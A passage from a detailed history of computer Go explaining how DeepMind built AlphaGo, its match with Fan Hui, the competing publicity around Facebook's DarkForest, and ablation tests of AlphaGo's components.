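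The proposals appear in a revised version of the paper that also cites DeepMind's article on AlphaGo. They are therefore good evidence of what Tian and Zhu thought DarkForest lacked, but weak evidence that they had thought of pairing a move network with an evaluation network before DeepMind announced that it had done so.

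## How AlphaGo was built and beat Fan Hui, 2014 to October 2015

DeepMind's project began with the problem of evaluating positions, which DarkForest left to hand-written rollouts. David Silver, who led the project, told Communications of the ACM that the team first asked whether a deep network could predict the winner or find a good move from a pattern of stones. He thought that if a network could play at amateur dan level just by looking at a position and picking a move, it was time to speed up the project. The December 2014 network, which played at around 1 kyu or 1 dan, roughly met this condition.

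Accounts differ on when the project began. Hurley (2025), in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, follows Google in dating it to 2013, when Silver worked with Aja Huang, and says Chris Maddison joined in 2014. Zemel, in *Lecture 16*, dates the start to summer 2014 and calls it Maddison's internship project. Silver told Hurley that the team had spent about two years on AlphaGo before its match with Lee Sedol in March 2016, which fits the later date better. The core team, which had about 12 people at its largest, tested ideas such as a different network design and tracked the results on an internal leaderboard.

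Some of the team had worked on game programs for years. The computer games and reinforcement learning groups at the University of Alberta had supervised Silver, Huang and a third team member, Marc Lanctot, according to University of Alberta's *Deep minds master the game of Go*. Ioannis Antonoglou, an engineer on the team, said in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* that Huang, a strong amateur player, had worked on Go for about a decade before AlphaGo.

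The team trained four models and used three of them in the program that played Fan Hui.

| Model | Training data | Training | Use during a game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy network | 28.4 million positions from KGS | 3 weeks on 50 GPUs | Supplies the priors |
| Rollout policy | 8 million positions from another server, Tygem | Not reported | Plays the rollouts |
| Self-play policy network | 1.28 million games against its own earlier versions | 1 day on 50 GPUs | None |
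| Value network | 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game | 1 week on 50 GPUs | Evaluates positions |

### Learning from expert moves

DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict expert moves, as Tian and Zhu did at Facebook. The network has 13 layers. The first applies 5-by-5 filters, the next eleven apply 3-by-3 filters, and the last turns their output into a probability for each point. The version that played Fan Hui has 192 filters per layer, half as many as DarkForest.

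Its input has 48 planes. Some mark the stones, how recently each was played, and the liberties of each group. Others describe the effects of a move at each point, such as how many stones it would capture and how many liberties the resulting group would have. Two hold the result of a small ladder search.

The training data came from 160,000 games by KGS players of 6 to 9 dan. Silver and colleagues set aside a million positions for testing and added all eight rotations and reflections of each position. The Edinburgh group had instead built the board's symmetry into the filters.

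The 57.0% accuracy that Silver and colleagues emphasised comes from a larger network than the one used in the match. The larger network has 256 filters and averages its predictions over all eight orientations of a position. The match network predicts 55.4% of moves, about the same as DeepMind's 2014 network, but takes less than a tenth of the time. DeepMind compared several designs with the match network, both in games without search and in games where each network guided AlphaGo's search.

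| Policy network | Moves predicted | Time per position | Games won without search | Games won with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 filters | 54.6% | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| 192 filters (match network) | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 filters | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 filters, average of 8 orientations | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

The most accurate network played best without search but by far the worst with it. It took 55 milliseconds per position, so the search could examine fewer positions in its fixed time. Between 128 and 256 filters, the gain in accuracy roughly offset the loss of speed.

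DeepMind also trained versions with fewer input planes. A network given only the stones predicted 47.6% of moves and won 25% of its games against the match network when they played without search. Adding the planes for how recently each stone was played raised accuracy to 54.7%, but the win rate only to 30%. All the other planes together added less than a point of accuracy but raised the win rate to 50%. The result supports Clark and Storkey's suspicion that knowing the previous moves helps a network's predictions more than its play. The recency planes helped more in games with search, however, raising the win rate from 15% to 34%.

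### A fast model for the rollouts

A policy network is too slow to play rollouts. At 3 milliseconds a move, a rollout of 200 moves would take 0.6 seconds. DeepMind therefore trained a much simpler model, the rollout policy, which picks a move in 2 microseconds and plays the same 200 moves in 0.4 milliseconds.

The rollout policy uses the 3-by-3 pattern around each possible move and a diamond of 12 points around the previous move. It adds up learned weights for these patterns and a few hand-written features, then turns the totals into probabilities. It predicts 24.2% of expert moves, less than half as many as the policy network. A single processor thread can play about 1,000 rollouts a second from an empty board.

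Silver and colleagues put less Go knowledge into AlphaGo's rollouts than the leading programs used, and instead made the rollouts copy moves from the tree search. AlphaGo stores moves from its tree with the patterns around them, and when one of those patterns appears in a rollout, it plays the stored move with high probability. This improves the rollouts in local fights that the search has already examined.

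### Improving the policy through self-play

Experts sometimes make mistakes, and a network that imitates them learns those too. DeepMind next made a copy of the supervised network and trained it to win games. This is reinforcement learning, because the training signal is the result of the game. After each game, the training algorithm changes the weights in proportion to

$$\Delta\rho \propto \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z_t$$

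where *ρ* stands for the network's weights, *aₜ* is the move played in position *sₜ*, and *zₜ* is +1 if the player who made the move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The fraction is the direction in which to change the weights to make the move more likely. For the winner's moves, the algorithm follows this direction, and for the loser's moves it goes the opposite way.

This rule is crude because it also rewards blunders in games the player won. But blunders occur more often in losses than in wins, so over many games their probability falls on average. This takes a large number of games, and DeepMind ran 10,000 batches of 128 games.

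In each batch, the network played an earlier version of itself, chosen at random from a pool. Every 500 batches, the current version joined the pool. This was meant to keep the network from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version.

DeepMind ran the whole training process twice. On the second pass, it replaced the game's result, *zₜ*, with *zₜ* − *v*(*sₜ*), where *v*(*sₜ*) is the value network's estimate of that result. If a player was already almost certain to win, the moves that followed earned little credit for the win. Silver and colleagues reported a small gain from the change.

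The network trained by self-play beat the supervised one in more than 80% of games. Without search, it won 85% of games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations per move, compared with 11% for DeepMind's 2014 network. That win rate puts it about 300 Elo points above Pachi, a 2-dan program, or at a little over 3 dan. DarkForest's best network won about 73% against Pachi at the same setting, so the two networks were about 130 points apart, assuming Pachi played equally well in both laboratories.

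### Teaching a network to judge positions

The fourth model, the value network, takes a position and predicts the result of the game. In the paper's notation the quantity to predict is

$$v^p(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,z_t \mid s_t = s,\; a_{t \ldots T} \sim p\,]$$

which is the average result from position *s* if the policy *p* chooses every move for both sides until the game ends at step *T*. Ideally, *p* would be perfect play. DeepMind used its strongest network, the one trained by self-play, as a substitute.

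The value network has nearly the same design as the policy network, but its last layers reduce the board to a single number between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win). It has one more input plane, showing whether Black is to move, because White receives the 7.5 bonus points. Training reduces the average of (*z* − *v*)², where *z* is the game's result (+1 or −1) and *v* is the network's output. If the network gives a position 0.6 and the player to move wins, the squared error is 0.16. If that player loses, it is 2.56.

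DeepMind's first attempt used complete human games from KGS and failed because the network overfitted, meaning it fit its training examples well but did badly on new ones. The average error was 0.19 on the training positions but never fell below 0.37 on the test positions.

The 29.4 million KGS positions contained only 160,000 separate results, because the roughly 180 positions from each game all had the same label, the winner of that game. Consecutive positions also differed by only a single stone. A large network could therefore learn to recognise a game and recall who won it without learning to judge the position. The policy network did not have this problem because each position had its own label, the expert's next move.

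To fix this, DeepMind took only one position from each game. This required tens of millions of games, far more than were available from strong players on KGS, so DeepMind had its policy networks play them. For each game, the program drew a random number *U* between 1 and 450. The supervised network played the first *U* − 1 moves, the program played one legal move at random, and the self-play network then played both sides to the end. DeepMind kept only the position immediately after the random move and the final result.

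The supervised network and the random move made the positions more varied. The self-play network had to play the rest of the game because the value network was meant to learn the outcome of games between two copies of the self-play network. DeepMind took the position after the random move so that the self-play network chose every move that followed.

With 30 million positions of this kind, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the gap had shrunk from 0.18 to 0.008. The small gap shows that the network was no longer memorising results, though the test errors of 0.37 and 0.234 are not exactly comparable because the two tests used different positions.

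Silver and colleagues also compared the value network with rollouts on positions from expert games. One evaluation by the network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts by the fast rollout policy. It was nearly as accurate as the average of 100 rollouts by the self-play network and used 15,000 times less computation. That ratio would be expected if a rollout lasts about 150 moves and each move needs one run of the network.

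At Facebook, Tian had found value networks difficult to train because each position provides only one number to learn from. DeepMind's solution took a lot of computation. Training the three networks took a total of 29 days on 50 GPUs, or 1,450 GPU-days, not including the time to play the 30 million games, which Silver and colleagues did not report. At the rate of the self-play stage, which produced 1.28 million games a day while also training the network, 50 GPUs would have needed about 23 days to play them. This estimate is probably too high, since playing games without training is faster, but it suggests that generating the data may have taken as much computation as the training. In *AlphaGo*, Google's announcement, Silver and Hassabis (2016) acknowledged needing "a huge amount of compute power" and credited Google's cloud service with providing it.

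### How the search combined the networks

AlphaGo's search has the usual four steps of MCTS, but it uses the policy network to choose which branch to follow and the value network to help score the position at the end of it. In the selection step, the program follows the move with the highest sum of two terms:

$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) = c\, P(s,a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

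*Q*(*s*,*a*) is the average score of the passes that went through move *a* from position *s*, on the scale from −1 to +1. *P*(*s*,*a*) is the prior from the policy network, *N*(*s*,*a*) is the number of visits to the move, and the sum under the root is the total visits to all moves in the position. The constant *c* was 5 in the Fan Hui match. Silver and colleagues called the rule a variant of PUCT, an algorithm C. D. Rosin published in 2011.

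The bonus *u* is large for a move with a high prior and shrinks as the move collects visits. The older rule gave the same bonus to every move with the same number of visits. For example, if Black is to move, the search has made 100 passes, and the policy network has spread some of its probability thinly over many unvisited moves, each of those moves gets a smaller bonus than an unvisited move with a high prior would.

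| Move | Prior *P* | Visits *N* | Average score *Q* | Bonus *u* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.30 | 28 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | −0.40 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The square root of 100 is 10, so B's bonus is 5 × 0.30 × 10 / 29 = 0.52. B has the highest total, so the search follows it, although A has the better average. The search chooses each reply the same way until it reaches a position at the edge of the tree, called a leaf.

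The program then scores the leaf *s_L* in two ways. The value network gives its estimate *v*(*s_L*), and the rollout policy plays the game out to a result *z_L*. The score combines the two:

$$V(s_L) = (1-\lambda)\, v(s_L) + \lambda z_L$$

DeepMind set *λ* to 0.5, which gives the value network and the rollout equal weight. If the value network gives Black 0.30 and Black loses the rollout, the score is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35. This lowers B's average from 0.05 to 0.036. After 29 visits B's bonus is 0.50, so its total falls to 0.54. A's total is now 0.55, so the next pass goes to A. If Black had won the rollout, the score would have been 0.65, and B would have stayed ahead at 0.57.

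The value network estimates how a game between strong players would end, and a rollout plays out a game between weak players to get an exact result. Silver and colleagues suggested that the two methods complement each other. The version of AlphaGo that weighted the two equally won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

AlphaGo's search never permanently excludes a move, whereas DarkForest's could. An unvisited move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of 0.05 after the search has passed through its position 100 times, and 0.5 after 10,000 times, when it can compete with the leading moves.

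### Why the weaker policy guided the search

AlphaGo's search used the supervised policy network. The self-play network beat the supervised one in four games out of five, but AlphaGo became weaker when DeepMind tried it in the search. Silver and colleagues attributed this to humans choosing "a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move.

Suppose two moves look good and the second is better. A network that imitates experts might give them priors of 0.40 and 0.30, because some experts would play one and some the other. Training a network to win does not keep the second move likely if the first usually wins, so that network might give them 0.95 and 0.02. In the formula above, the second move's bonus is then 15 times smaller than with the supervised network, and the search may take a long time to find that the move is better. A search mainly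 needs the right move to be among those it examines early, while a player without search needs its first choice to be right.

Silver and colleagues qualified this explanation with "presumably" and reported no experiment testing it. It is consistent with Facebook's results, where a search limited to two moves did well against its own network but worse against people. The ranking was reversed for position evaluation, where a value network trained on the self-play network's games made AlphaGo stronger than one trained on the supervised network's games. The self-play network therefore contributed only the games it produced, and it did not run during the match.

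### Running the networks and the search in parallel

Like DeepMind's 2014 program, AlphaGo searches asynchronously, with the networks on GPUs and the tree search and rollouts on CPUs. When a search thread reaches a leaf, it queues the position for the value network and immediately starts a rollout. The program passes the rollout's result back up the tree when the rollout ends, and the network's estimate when the GPU finishes. It keeps two running averages for each move, one of rollout results and one of network estimates, and combines them using the weight *λ* to obtain *Q*.

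The policy network worked differently because it had to run only once for each position in the tree. AlphaGo added a position to the tree after the move leading to it had collected about 40 visits. While the position waited for a GPU, the search used priors from a simple pattern model, similar to the rollout policy but with more features. The policy network's output then replaced these priors. AlphaGo adjusted the visit threshold during play so that positions did not join the queue faster than the GPUs could evaluate them. It sent positions to the GPU one at a time, instead of in batches as in 2014, to get each result as early as possible.

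DeepMind used virtual losses to keep AlphaGo's 40 search threads from all following the same path. Tian and Zhu had added random noise for the same purpose. While a thread is exploring a move, the program records three extra losses for that move, which makes it look worse and steers the other threads toward different moves. The program removes these losses when the rollout is finished.

At the end of the search, the program plays the most visited move. If that move does not also have the best average value, it searches longer before playing. It keeps the part of the tree below the chosen move for the next turn and continues searching while the opponent thinks. It resigns when it estimates its chance of winning at under 10%. It has no library of opening moves.

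DeepMind built two versions of the program. The single-machine version used 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, with six GPUs running the value network and two running the policy network. The distributed version, which played Fan Hui, used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. One master machine held the whole tree and chose the branches, while the other machines ran the rollouts and the networks and sent back the results. Antonoglou described AlphaGo as mostly an engineering achievement, because the team had to keep delays short and throughput high and build the infrastructure to train the networks at that scale.

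Even with this hardware, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, according to Silver and colleagues.

### Testing against other programs

DeepMind ran a tournament between AlphaGo and five other programs (Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go), with at most five seconds per move. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games. The distributed version won all its games against the other programs and 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

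Each program ran on the same type of machine in the best configuration it supported, but their computing power was unequal because AlphaGo used eight GPUs and the other programs used none. Crazy Stone ran on 32 CPUs and Zen on 8. Faster hardware would have helped the other programs somewhat, but probably not enough to account for AlphaGo's record of 494 wins and 1 loss.

To measure the gap, DeepMind also gave the strongest opponents four handicap stones. The single-machine version won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. This handicap was slightly smaller than usual because DeepMind kept White's 7.5-point bonus for moving second, which White gives up in a standard handicap game. It did so because it had trained the value network only to evaluate games with the bonus. By the paper's count, four stones under these rules equal three free moves, against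 three and a half under the usual rules, so the "4 free moves" in Silver and Hassabis's announcement is an overstatement.

| Program | KGS rank | Elo rating | Elo rating with four stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | – | 3,140 | – |
| AlphaGo, single machine | – | 2,890 | – |
| Crazy Stone | 6 dan | 1,929 | 2,526 |
| Zen | 6 dan | 1,888 | 2,413 |
| Pachi | 2 dan | 1,298 | 1,756 |
| Fuego | – | 1,148 | – |
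| GNU Go | 5 kyu | 431 | – |

On this scale, the single-machine version was about 960 points stronger than Crazy Stone, or slightly more than four amateur ranks at 230 points each. The four stones were worth about 460 to 600 points, or two to two and a half ranks. The usual rule of one stone per rank would predict four ranks, so it does not hold well for these programs. The distributed version had 22 times as many GPUs as the single machine and was 250 points stronger, about one rank.

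### The match with Fan Hui

Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional living in France, won the European championship in 2013, 2014 and 2015. DeepMind invited him to its London office, where he played ten games against AlphaGo behind closed doors from 5 to 9 October 2015. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, refereed the games. His report appeared in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond and Manning, 2016).

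They played two games a day. The morning games were formal, with one hour per player followed by three 30-second periods of byoyomi, in which a player uses up a period only by taking more than 30 seconds on a move. The afternoon games were informal, and the players had only the three byoyomi periods. Fan had chosen the time limits and conditions in advance, and both sides had agreed that only the formal games would decide the match.

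| Date | Formal game | Informal game |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | AlphaGo won by 2.5 points | Fan Hui won by resignation |
| 6 October | AlphaGo won by resignation | AlphaGo won by resignation |
| 7 October | AlphaGo won by resignation | AlphaGo won by resignation |
| 8 October | AlphaGo won by resignation | AlphaGo won by resignation |
| 9 October | AlphaGo won by resignation | Fan Hui won by resignation |

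AlphaGo won the match 5–0 and the informal games 3–2. Manning's report gives the margin in the first game as 1.5 points instead of the 2.5 in the *Nature* paper.

The games were played on an ordinary board. Huang placed AlphaGo's stones and entered Fan's moves into the computer, while another DeepMind employee pressed the clock. Manning said in the British Go Association's *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* that the games took place under full tournament conditions and that playing a machine put Fan at no disadvantage. Fan thought he would do better with longer time limits. In the first game he used up his hour and reached his last 30-second period, while AlphaGo used about 45 minutes. Because AlphaGo played quickly, Fan also had less time to think during its turns. Both his wins came in the faster games, which suggests the opposite, but five games of each type are too few to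 draw a conclusion.

AlphaGo made serious mistakes in some games it won, according to Manning's comments, which he wrote after discussing the games with Fan and Huang. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 45 was an error, but Fan missed the reply that would have exploited it. In the third, AlphaGo gave up a very large corner without getting enough in return. Manning, in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, called its move 60 "particularly crass". Fan then attacked too ambitiously with move 65 and lost a game that a simpler move would probably have won. He was so upset that he went for a walk to compose himself.

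Manning also noticed that AlphaGo did not play aggressively unless it was behind. He had played it before the match and lost by about 17 points. He was sure it had dan strength but unsure it had professional strength, because it seemed to make a few elementary errors. He added that it might have been playing safely because it was ahead. Programs that maximise their chance of winning rather than their margin often give up points this way.

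Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the first four games, thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but could not say by how much. She doubted it was ready for the world's best players, though she wondered whether it might play better against a stronger opponent.

AlphaGo's superiority was less certain than its 5–0 formal score suggests. Over all ten games it won 8–2, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. With so few games, its true winning rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 94%, equivalent to a lead of between zero and nearly 500 points.

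This uncertainty also affects the ratings in the table of programs. DeepMind fixed the scale by setting Fan's rating at 2,908, the figure on a public list of professionals, and added the ten games to the tournament results without adjusting for the different time limits. The gaps between the programs are based on many more games, but the whole group's position relative to human players depends on these ten. Maddison told the University of Toronto that the games against Fan gave the team an "anchor" for AlphaGo's strength in October, and that the team did not know how strong the program had become by the time it faced Lee Sedol.

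## What each laboratory knew and published, October 2015 to January 2016

DeepMind kept the Fan Hui result secret for 110 days after the last game. Facebook had not yet told the public that it was working on Go when the match ended, but during those 110 days it announced its program, published a paper about it and entered it in a public tournament. On 27 January 2016 the two companies made news about Go within hours of each other, and much of the press nevertheless described a close race that Google had just won.

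| Date | Event | Known at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2015 | Tian puts darkforest on KGS | Publicly, but not who made it |
| 5–9 October | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | To DeepMind and a few outsiders |
| 21 October | Demis Hassabis of DeepMind hints at a surprise in Go | Widely from 24 November |
| About 3 November | Facebook announces its Go program | Publicly |
| 11 November | *Nature* receives the AlphaGo paper | Confidentially |
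| By 23 November | Tian and Zhu post the first version of their paper | Publicly |
| 5 January 2016 | *Nature* accepts the AlphaGo paper | Confidentially |
| 10 January | DarkForest comes third in the KGS tournament | Publicly |
| 27 January, about 8:00 in London | Mark Zuckerberg posts about Go and links to a revised DarkForest paper | Publicly |
| 27 January, about 18:00 in London | *Nature* publishes the AlphaGo paper | Publicly |

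### A secret match and a public hint

DeepMind kept the match secret. Jon Diamond of the British Go Association phoned Manning, who would referee the match, to ask whether he was free that week, but would not say why. DeepMind explained the job only after Manning had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

DeepMind was more open about its ambition. Business Insider reported that Hassabis, its chief executive, said in a 2015 talk at the British Museum that he and many of his 150 researchers wanted to build a program that could beat Go. Anyone at Facebook who followed the field could therefore have known that DeepMind was working on the game, and DeepMind's 2014 paper had shown how that work began.

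Twelve days after the last game, Hassabis gave an interview to Dario De Toffoli, an old opponent from the Mind Sports Olympiad. De Toffoli remarked that there might be a surprise about Go. Hassabis agreed that "in a few months there will be quite a big surprise", but did not mention a match or a method (De Toffoli, 2015, *Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*).

The hint reached Go players a month later through American Go E-Journal's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He's Cracked Go* (2015). The journal relied on the technology site Re/code, which attributed the remark to an interview with the Royal Society of London. The question and answer are almost the same as in De Toffoli's transcript, so either Hassabis gave the hint twice or Re/code named the wrong interview. If the October date is right, he was not responding to Facebook, which had not yet announced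 its program.

Informed outsiders learned little from the hint. On 25 November, Kierulf guessed that Google would take an approach similar to Facebook's and concentrate on predicting moves. He thought that Zen and Crazy Stone were safe as long as both companies looked for general solutions rather than building something specific to Go. By then AlphaGo had beaten a professional, and DeepMind had submitted the paper describing it to *Nature* two weeks earlier.

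### What Facebook announced in 2015

Facebook's chief technology officer made the company's first official statement on Go in *New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Schroepfer, 2015). He listed the Go program as an example of research on planning, alongside work on recognising objects in photographs and answering questions about them. He wrote that "after a few months of playing" the program matched other published AI systems and was as good as a very strong human player.

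Contrary to that sentence, DarkForest had learned from records of human games rather than by playing. It was also weaker than the sentence suggests. Without search, the network settled at about 1 dan when its games on KGS began to count for a rating three weeks later. Search made it stronger, but the first version of the paper reported only small search settings.

Schroepfer had also told reporters that the system was two or three months old and could already beat programs built solely with older techniques, according to American Go E-Journal (2015). It could beat open-source programs at limited settings, but Zen and Crazy Stone, the strongest programs of the older kind, were still well ahead.

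Wired reported in early December that Google and Facebook were racing to solve Go, and the American Go E-Journal summarised the article on 13 December. Rob Fergus, a Facebook researcher who had advised Tian and Zhu, told Wired that the aim was to advance AI, but acknowledged a friendly rivalry with Google. AlphaGo had beaten a professional two months earlier, but readers had good reason to think that the contest was still open, and nobody at Facebook is known to have been aware of the win in December.

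### The post of 27 January

Zuckerberg published his post a little before midnight in California on Tuesday 26 January, according to Guarino in *Google's A.I. Beats Facebook in Race to Win at the Ancient Game*. It was then almost 8:00 on Wednesday in London, which explains why an archive record, *Zuckerberg Facebook post and video about FB's AI Progress on Go* (2016), is dated 27 January, and why some articles put the post on the day before DeepMind's announcement and others on the same day. In *No Go*, a pseudonymous Guardian column, HAL 90210 (2016) counted about ten hours between the post and the announcement.

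*Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go*, from the British Go Association, reproduces the full text of Zuckerberg's post. He wrote that scientists had been trying for 20 years to teach computers to win at Go and that "we're getting close". He said Facebook had taken six months to build a program that could move in 0.1 seconds and still match systems that took years to build, and that its search modelled every possible move.

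He seems to have described two versions of DarkForest as one. Only the network without search could move in 0.1 seconds, and at 3 dan it was stronger than Pachi but weaker than Zen. The version that matched Zen's level took 13 seconds a move, and its search ignored nearly all possible moves.

Guarino accused Zuckerberg of a worse error. Zuckerberg had opened by writing that the best human players could still beat the best programs, a claim Guarino said he "likely knew was wrong". But on the evidence published that day, the claim could still have been true. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, far from the best in the world, and DeepMind had arranged a March match with Lee Sedol to find out whether AlphaGo could beat a top player. Zuckerberg did not mention that a program had beaten a professional, though he may not have known it.

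The paper Mark Zuckerberg linked to was a revision of the November one that added DarkForest's third place in the January tournament. The BBC's *Google achieves AI 'breakthrough' by beating Go champion* contrasted his statement that Facebook was "getting close" to winning at Go with the amateur strength that Tian and Zhu had reported. Tian and Zhu revised the paper again after DeepMind's announcement, and that version ranks DarkForest level with the best Go programs "except for AlphaGo".

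### Did Facebook hurry its update?

Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook in the race to build an algorithm* (2016) is the source of the claim that Facebook heard of DeepMind's announcement and rushed out the revised paper. Its reporter wrote that Facebook "may have gotten wind" of the news and noted several typing errors in the paper. An unnamed source said that people in Facebook's AI team had heard rumours of the announcement, and that "I believe he (Zuckerberg) knew." The article also cites a journalist's tweet that someone had tipped them off before Zuckerberg posted.

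Other writers had the same suspicion but offered no further evidence. Guarino called the post a "preemptive strike", and Popular Science's *An Ancient Board Game Sparks New Rivalry Between Google and Facebook* found the timing suspicious. On the forum Life in 19x19, a player suggested that the timing of the two announcements was not a coincidence. mumps, in *Facebook is developing a Go AI*, replied that only Facebook could have chosen the timing, because DeepMind had to wait for *Nature*. mumps was right, since *Nature* had accepted the paper three weeks earlier and DeepMind could not have published it in response to a ten-hour-old post.

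Rumours about AlphaGo could have spread in several ways by late January. Fan, Manning and the AlphaGo paper's reviewers all knew about the program, and *Nature* normally sends forthcoming papers to journalists under embargo some days before publication. Facebook also had an ordinary reason to update its own paper, because since November DarkForest had reached 5 dan and finished third in a tournament. These results explain the revision, but not why Zuckerberg promoted it in the hours before DeepMind's news. It seems more likely than not that he had heard something, but Facebook has not confirmed it, and the only direct testimony is one anonymous person's belief.

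Even if the claim is true, it concerns publicity. The tournament had taken place on 10 January, and Tian could not have learned DeepMind's method from a rumour that it had beaten a professional.

### How independent the two programs were

Both programs were built around a move-prediction network. Facebook took this network from published work, chiefly DeepMind's 2014 paper, so the two laboratories did not discover it independently.

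In Google's announcement, Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo's network predicted 57% of expert moves and that the previous record was 44%, a comparison Guarino repeated. Read alone, the announcement suggests that AlphaGo improved move prediction by 13 points in one step. But the 44% was Clark and Storkey's result. DeepMind's own network had reached 55% by the end of 2014, and Tian and Zhu's reached about 57%. In the *Nature* paper, Silver and colleagues limited the comparison to other research groups' results at the date of submission. That claim holds because *Nature* received the paper on 11 November, shortly before Tian and Zhu posted theirs.

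Combining the network with a tree search was also a published idea, but each laboratory engineered its own search, and the designs differed. DarkForest's search used the network's probabilities only to choose candidate moves, while AlphaGo's used them as priors throughout. If Facebook had known the details of DeepMind's search, it would have had little reason to discard the probabilities.

Facebook added the three-move training target on its own. DeepMind's published networks predict only the next move, and the three-move version of DarkForest appeared on KGS after the match in London. DeepMind could hardly have learned anything from the first version either. Its three networks took 29 days to train, and each depended on the one before, so DeepMind must have begun by about 6 September to be ready for Fan Hui on 5 October. Darkforest had then been on KGS for less than a week, under a name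 that didn't identify its maker, and people watching its games could see its moves but not its method.

DeepMind's separate contribution was the value network and the self-play games that made its training possible. Researchers had trained small networks to judge Go positions since the 1990s, but training a large one on one position from each of millions of self-play games was new, and Facebook had nothing like it. Tian did try to train value networks, but he described the attempts in an article he submitted in April 2016, so he may have made them after reading DeepMind's paper.

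Tian wrote that DarkForest's rollouts gained part of AlphaGo's ability to play fast, fairly good moves about two months after he borrowed Pachi's rules in December. By then, DeepMind had published its method in *Nature*.

### What a leak would have left behind

If DeepMind's methods had reached Facebook early, DarkForest should have changed before 27 January in ways that its published sources do not explain. The clearest sign would be a value network trained on self-play. A search guided by priors would be a weaker sign, since Maddison and colleagues had already described one. Tian and Zhu's program had neither in January. It judged positions by hand-written rules from Pachi, and its main improvements since November were those rules, bug fixes and many more GPUs.

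This is good evidence that Facebook didn't use leaked information. It doesn't rule out that someone there heard about the value network but lacked the time or computing power to build one, because a program contains only the ideas its makers managed to implement. Dated code, training logs and internal messages from both companies could settle the question, especially if they showed when Tian first tried to train a value network and what prompted him.

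## What made AlphaGo stronger than DarkForest

DarkForest and AlphaGo both combined a move-prediction network with tree search. But in January 2016, DarkForest was roughly as strong as Zen and Crazy Stone, while AlphaGo on a single machine was about 1,000 Elo points stronger than either. The table compares the two programs that month, using the darkfmcts3 version of DarkForest.

| | DarkForest | AlphaGo |
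|---|---|---|
| Move-prediction network | 12 layers, 384 filters, trained to predict three moves | 13 layers, 192 filters, trained to predict one move |
| Expert moves predicted | About 57% for this design | 55.4% |
| Value network | None | Trained on 30 million self-play positions |
| Rollouts | Hand-written rules based on Pachi's | Learned pattern model that also repeats moves from the tree |
| Moves the search considers | The network's top three or five | All legal moves, guided by priors |
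| While the network is busy | The search waits | The search continues with a simpler model |
| Human games in training | 75,000 professional games | 160,000 KGS games, plus 8 million positions from Tygem |
| Self-play games | None | About 31 million |
| GPUs in training | 4 for about two weeks | 50 for 29 days, plus those that played the self-play games |
| GPUs in play | 44 (64 in the January tournament) | 8 on one machine, 176 against Fan Hui |
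| Time per move | 13 seconds | Up to 5 seconds in tests against programs |
| People | Tian, with an intern for the first months and some engineering help | 20 authors, with a core team of up to 12 |
| Duration | 8 to 9 months | At least 12 months before the Fan Hui match |

The two programs differ in almost every row of the table, so it can't show on its own which differences mattered. DeepMind's own tests of AlphaGo with parts removed give the best evidence.

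### What AlphaGo lost without each part

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo by ablation, which means removing components of a system to see how much strength it loses. They held a tournament between seven versions of single-machine AlphaGo, each with five seconds per move on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs.

| Version | Elo rating | Loss from full version |
|---|---|---|
| Full single-machine AlphaGo | 2,890 | – |
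| No value network | 2,416 | 474 |
| No rollouts | 2,177 | 713 |
| No policy network | 2,077 | 813 |
| Value network only, with search | 1,655 | 1,235 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 | 1,373 |
| Rollouts only, with search | 1,457 | 1,433 |

The versions that searched without a policy network took their priors from the simple pattern model that AlphaGo normally used while it waited for the GPUs. When DeepMind removed one network, it gave that network's GPUs to the other, so the version without a value network ran the policy network on all eight GPUs instead of two. The losses in strength would probably have been larger if the freed GPUs had been left idle.

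Removing the value network, the rollouts and the policy network one at a time lowered AlphaGo's rating by 474, 713 and 813 points. AlphaGo led Crazy Stone, rated 1,929, by 961 points and Zen, rated 1,888, by 1,002. The three losses add up to 2,000 points, about twice either lead, so they don't show how much of the lead came from each part.

The losses overlap because the parts depend on each other. The search needs both good candidate moves and a way to tell which of them wins, so the gain from adding one part depends on what the program already has. Adding the policy network to the rollouts-only version, rated 1,457, gains 959 points, and then adding the value network gains 474. In the opposite order, the value network gains 620 points and the policy network 813. The policy network accounts for 57% to 67% of the total gain of 1,433 points, so the larger share came from the kind of network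 that Facebook also had.

In 2016, Tian drew a similar conclusion from the same ratings. He described the value network as a finishing touch that lifted single-machine AlphaGo from the top amateur level of 7 to 8 dan to professional strength. He found it striking that the value network alone judged positions less well than rollouts alone, with ratings of 2,177 and 2,416. His explanation was that the value network matters more in the quiet early part of a game, while playing the position out matters more in complicated fights over which groups survive.

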